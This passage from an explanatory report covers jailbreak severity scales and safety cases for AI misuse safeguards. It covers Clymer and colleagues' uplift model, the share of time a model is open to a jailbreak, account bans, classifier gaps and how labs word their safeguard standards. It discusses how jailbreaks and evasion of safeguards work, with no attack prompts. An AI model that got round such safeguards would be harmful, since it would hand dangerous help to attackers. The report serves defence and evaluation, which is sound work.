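| CJS | Cyber jailbreaks | Capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponisation, discoverability | CJS-0 to CJS-4 |
| CNAS's proposal | Jailbreaks on any subject | Universality, depth, unlocks, diffusion | Four judgements, no formula |
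| 0DIN's score | Jailbreaks on any subject | Companies and models affected, range of subjects, danger of the answers | 0 to 10 |

CNAS uses "depth" to mean whether a jailbreak works for one question, a conversation, or a long task that the model carries out by itself. CJS has no separate axis for this, though depth was the main limitation of UK AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5. "Unlocks" is close to capability gain, and "diffusion" covers how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique.

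0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives 40% of the weight to the number of companies and models affected, 30% to flexibility across subjects and 30% to the danger of the answers. A jailbreak with full marks for subjects and danger, but hardly any for companies and models, would score about 6 out of 10. The same jailbreak could well be critical under CJS if it worked only on Fable 5 and gave experts abilities they could get nowhere else. 0DIN's weights suit a company that sells warnings to users of many models. A government worried about the most capable model would probably prefer CJS.

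Resilient Cyber called Anthropic's four criteria a solid foundation but wanted them to cover the setting in which a model works. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that can change a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. CVSS base scores also leave out the setting, and Resilient Cyber expects most organisations will not do the extra work of accounting for it when they assess jailbreaks.

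It also objected to AI companies maintaining the scale that rates their own failures, and suggested moving the work to an independent body such as OWASP, a software security non-profit. OWASP was already developing a scoring system for AI flaws in general, called AIVSS, then at version 0.8. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project and so has a stake in the recommendation, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave make a similar complaint from the perspective of people who find flaws. In Gleave's experience, developers listen to reports but dispute their severity, and they alone set the timetable for fixes.

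In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and how easy they are to deploy. These criteria seem much like three of the four CJS axes. Anthropic and Google take part in both efforts, so the two scales may merge.

It is unclear whether anyone has used CJS to score later jailbreaks of Fable 5 or Fable 5.2. Anthropic's statement that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of Fable 5.1 uses the name of the scale's top level, but it summarises a round of testing and does not score a particular jailbreak. Anthropic could show whether the scale works by giving the same 20 reported jailbreaks to several independent assessors and publishing how often they agreed. If one team rated a jailbreak CJS-1 and another CJS-3, the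 next dispute between a developer and a government would probably go much like the one in June.

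## From test results to a claim about deployment

A severity score describes one jailbreak, but a developer deciding whether to release a model has to judge the risk from every jailbreak that people might find and use while the model is available. That risk also depends on who attacks the model, how quickly the developer responds and how much harm the model's answers make possible.

Engineers of military equipment bring such evidence together in a safety case, which the UK Ministry of Defence defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, adopts this definition and describes two forms the argument can take when the risk is misuse. A developer can argue that the model cannot help with a dangerous task, even without safeguards.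 If the model can help, the developer has to argue that the safeguards stop people from using that ability.

The environment matters because companies often offer one model in several ways. A safety case for Fable 5 would not cover Mythos 5, the same model without the cyber blocks. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends judging each major way of offering a model separately.

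### AISI's five steps

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, sets out a process for developers:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and what the developer is assuming.
2. List the safeguards. Some stop a user from getting harmful behaviour out of the model, some keep dangerous users away from it, and some keep the other safeguards working over time.
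3. Gather evidence that they work, and have outsiders produce or check part of it.
4. Plan when to test again.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the requirement, and show the reasoning to outside reviewers.

A claim such as "no universal jailbreak found in 3,000 hours" covers only part of the third step. It leaves out who the attackers are and when the result will be out of date. AISI treats newly discovered ways around safeguards as a reason to test a model again.

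The principles don't specify how strong safeguards have to be. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* addresses what developers should measure and what threshold they should set for a given level of risk. It introduces *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which gives a worked answer to both questions.

### From testers' hours to expected harm

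Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer whose model could help a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 cause large-scale harm. Specialists write a set of harmful requests that the novice would need answered, and red-teamers try to get the model to answer them. A grader scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). This gives a curve for each tester of requests fulfilled against hours spent getting around the safeguards. The developer combines the curves and extends them to longer periods.

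Account bans need a separate test, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them but doesn't ban them. A different team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account, and the developer adds that time to a tester's score for each ban. If opening a new account takes three days and a tester would have lost four accounts, the developer adds 12 days.

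The next step is an "uplift model", which estimates how much harm the AI assistant adds. Suppose a novice needs r answers and can make Q useful requests a day. With the unprotected model, this takes r/Q days and gives a chance of success p_pre(r/Q). Safeguards add E(r) days of evasion, so the novice reaches the same chance of success later:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

The expected harm per year is then

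a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a success, and f(t) describes how long people persist before they stop. Subtracting the harm expected if the assistant did not exist gives the uplift.

Suppose a novice using the unprotected model has a 10% chance of success after working for 60 days and no chance if they stop sooner. If evading the safeguards adds 90 days, the novice has to work for 150. Of 100 novices who try each year, perhaps 20 would persist for 60 days but only 4 for 150. The safeguards would then cut expected successes from 2 a year to 0.4. If 0.3 a year would have succeeded without any AI assistant, the model's uplift falls from 1.7 successes a year to 0.1.

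This estimate can suddenly become obsolete if somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, because evading the safeguards then takes almost no time. Clymer and colleagues therefore give the developer three rules. The developer must not release a model whose estimated risk exceeds the threshold. It must keep the red team working after release and let the team search forums and buy jailbreaks on black markets. If it forecasts that the risk will exceed the threshold, it must strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within a month.

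The month is an arbitrary placeholder, but the paper shows how to test whether such a period is short enough. It simulates a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. With the example settings, the risk took three months to pass the threshold because novices still needed a long time to finish their projects. A month would be far too long for a harm that takes only a few days to carry out.

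### The share of time a model is open

The uplift model needs many inputs, and a developer can learn something useful from just two. Let T be the average number of days attackers need to find a new jailbreak of a stated standard, and R the average number of days it stays usable. If attackers start searching again each time the developer closes a jailbreak, n rounds take n(T + R) days, and attackers have a working jailbreak for nR of them. The model is therefore open for a share of the time equal to

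R / (T + R).

| Days to find a jailbreak (T) | Days it stays usable (R) | Share of time open |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 9% |
| 40 | 2 | 5% |
| 20 | 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 20 | 20 | 50% |
| 20 | 200 | 91% |
| 40 | 200 | 83% |

In practice, attackers also search while an earlier jailbreak still works. If they find jailbreaks at a steady rate throughout, the share of time the model is open becomes 1 − e^(−R/T). This makes little difference when R is short (9.5% instead of 9%), but when R is 200 days, the model is open almost all the time.

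Both formulas depend only on the ratio of R to T, so doubling T has the same effect as halving R, and the developer should choose whichever is easier. Raising T means resisting attacks that nobody has invented yet. R is the time to notice a jailbreak plus the time to fix it, and the developer should usually work on the longer of the two. If a developer takes 198 days to notice a jailbreak and 2 to fix it, cutting the fix to one day leaves the share at 91%, while noticing the jailbreak in 18 days cuts the share to 50%.

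A few unnoticed jailbreaks can dominate the average. Suppose the developer closes nine in ten jailbreaks after 2 days, but the tenth stays open for 200. R is then 21.8 days, and with a T of 20 days the model is open to a jailbreak 52% of the time. A developer that calculated R from the quick repairs alone would report 9%.

Gaps in safeguards can last for many months. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on contractors' traffic from May 2025 until April 2026. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, but they needed no jailbreak to get past those classifiers during that time.

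Detecting misuse and banning accounts reduce the time a given attacker can use a jailbreak. Suppose a jailbreak works for 200 days, but the developer bans each account after one day of misuse and the attacker needs three days to open another. The attacker can then use the jailbreak for about 50 days, which lowers the share from 91% to 23%. Each detection also gives the developer an example to train on, which could end the jailbreak for all attackers much sooner. Bans can also raise T if they interrupt people who are still searching for a jailbreak.

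Red-teaming results put a lower bound on T. By the usual 95% bound, 3,000 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak imply a rate of at most one per 1,000 hours. If attackers are as skilled as the testers, the lower bound on T is 20 days when they spend a combined 50 hours a day, but only 2 days when they spend 500.

Better tools can also shorten T. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its automated red-teaming system matched or beat the best human bounty submission in all 24 comparisons, which covered eight questions and three generations of its biological classifiers. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months. If a similar tool cut attackers' T from 20 days to 2, a developer with an R of 2 days would be open 50% of the time instead of 9%. To get back to 9%, the developer would have to close each jailbreak within about five hours.

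The share doesn't measure how long each opening lasts. A T of 20 days and an R of 2 days give the same 9% as a T of 2,000 and an R of 200. Someone who needs 14 days of help would have to use seven openings in the first case, spread over more than four months, but only one in the second. Developers should therefore report the longest opening along with the share.

### How developers word their standards

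Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies and noted that new laws increasingly use these documents to hold companies to account. It therefore matters whether an outsider could tell that a company had missed its own standard.

In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026), Anthropic promises classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers" for models that could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. (The policy had reached version 3.4 by July.) A team could test this by attacking the new and initial classifiers with the same tools. But the initial classifiers become easier to break as tools improve. If a new tool broke them in one hour, a system that lasted two hours would still meet the standard.

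The table compares that version with the example safety case.

| | Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 | Clymer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds | Novices with under $30,000 |
| Effort | No figure, only a comparison with older classifiers | Measured hours for each number of requests |
| Date | Set by each Risk Report | Continuous testing |
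| Expiry | None, but a new Risk Report every three to six months | When forecast risk exceeds the threshold |
| Fix time | None in the safeguard standard | One month |

Anthropic also recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" that small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It expects to do this itself but offers no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

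Anthropic's supporting reports are more specific. The company defines a "highly effective universal jailbreak" as one that extracts detailed, accurate and comprehensive information for most questions in a subject. Its February 2026 *Risk Report* has a section on how available such jailbreaks are and how the company deals with them, which are close to T and R. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* comes nearest to a safety case in the section on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. That section sets out eight numbered claims and a list of limitations. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the August report, calls the part on chemical and biological weapons less formal.

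OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* rules out deploying a model with "High" dangerous capability until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what that phrase means in practice, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* still calls it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". The phrase doesn't specify an attacker, a number of hours or a deadline, so a jailbreak found after release would not by itself show that OpenAI had missed its standard. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided overall risk does not rise.

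METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* singles out xAI and Magic for their heavy emphasis on quantitative benchmarks. Outsiders can check a benchmark score more easily than a claim made in words, but a score on a fixed set of prompts is a poor predictor of how well safeguards will hold up against attackers who adapt.

### Guesswork, self-grading and secrecy

Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. Errors in multiplied inputs compound, so a developer that underestimates five of them by a factor of two each will get an estimate of harm that is 32 times too low. Choosing cautious values for every input overestimates harm instead, and a model that constantly predicts disaster will burden companies, and they will start to ignore it.

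The risk model is more reliable for comparing safeguards than for showing that risk is below an absolute threshold. The number of attempts and the damage per success scale the estimated risk equally with or without a new classifier, so they cancel when the developer calculates the fraction of risk the classifier removes. That fraction still depends on how long people keep trying, which is largely guesswork.

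Developers also have an interest in passing their own tests. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs. Outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request external reviews of the company's Risk Reports. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust had not requested one for the August report by the time it was published.

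Outsiders can at least dispute a written argument. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that part of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Governments can also test safeguards directly. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving government testers the classifiers' scores so that they could refine their attacks. These checks reduce the problem of developers grading their own work, but the developer still chooses how much access to give.

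A more fundamental objection is that a single success could be catastrophic. If one answer is enough to cause the harm, a developer needs to know whether the model will ever be jailbroken, and the share of time it is vulnerable is of little use. If jailbreaks turn up at a steady rate, even a T of 2,000 days leaves a 17% chance of one within a year. The uplift model does count rare disasters, since a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an event that kills a million people adds 100 expected deaths a year. But the response rules depend on the developer having time to react.

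Clymer and colleagues accept that their safety case is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests, and they leave open how to handle fast-moving threats. Their approach suits projects that need weeks of help, which may include making a biological weapon. For faster harms, a developer could limit the ability to vetted users or try to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model. But current methods for removing knowledge after training are fragile, so withholding the model may sometimes be the only sound choice.

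Publishing the details of a safety case could show attackers which defences are weak or how long they have before a fix. AISI suggests giving the full reasoning to trusted reviewers and posting a redacted version. Clymer and colleagues want testers to have any description of the safeguards that the developer plans to publish, so that the test accounts for the help it would give attackers.

### A claim that could turn out false

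A developer could restate "no universal jailbreak found in 3,000 hours" like this:

> In February, specialists using the tools listed below spent 3,000 hours attacking this version of the model. They found no jailbreak that gave detailed, accurate answers to most of our test questions. We assume that attackers of similar skill will spend at most 50 hours a day on it. From 1 March to 31 August, we expect them to find such a jailbreak no more than once every 20 days on average. We expect to close each one within two days of its first successful use, on average, so attackers should have a working jailbreak at most 9% of the time. The claim expires on 31 August, or sooner if we weaken the safeguards or a newer tool finds jailbreaks more than once per 1,000 hours. We will publish the results in October.

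This version states the attacker, effort, date, expiry and fix time, and later events could show that it is wrong. The six months contain 184 days, so attackers should find about nine jailbreaks at most. If the developer learns of 20, the claim about T was almost certainly wrong, because if it were right, that many would turn up in only about one in a thousand such periods. The developer can also compare its assumption of 50 hours a day with the amount of suspicious traffic it sees.

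R is harder to check. When the developer learns of a jailbreak, it has to search old conversations for the first successful use. A developer that keeps conversations for only 30 days cannot look back further, so it should record a jailbreak that was already in use at the start of that period as lasting "at least 30 days". Jailbreaks it never notices will not appear in the results.

To estimate how many jailbreaks it misses, the developer could hire outsiders to secretly use known ones on the live system, under rules that keep the harmful answers from spreading. Suppose they use 20, and the developer closes 15 of them after two days each. When the exercise ends after 60 days, it still has not noticed the other five. R is then at least 16.5 days. If T is 20 days, attackers would have a working jailbreak at least 45% of the time, and the developer would have to withdraw its claim of 9%.
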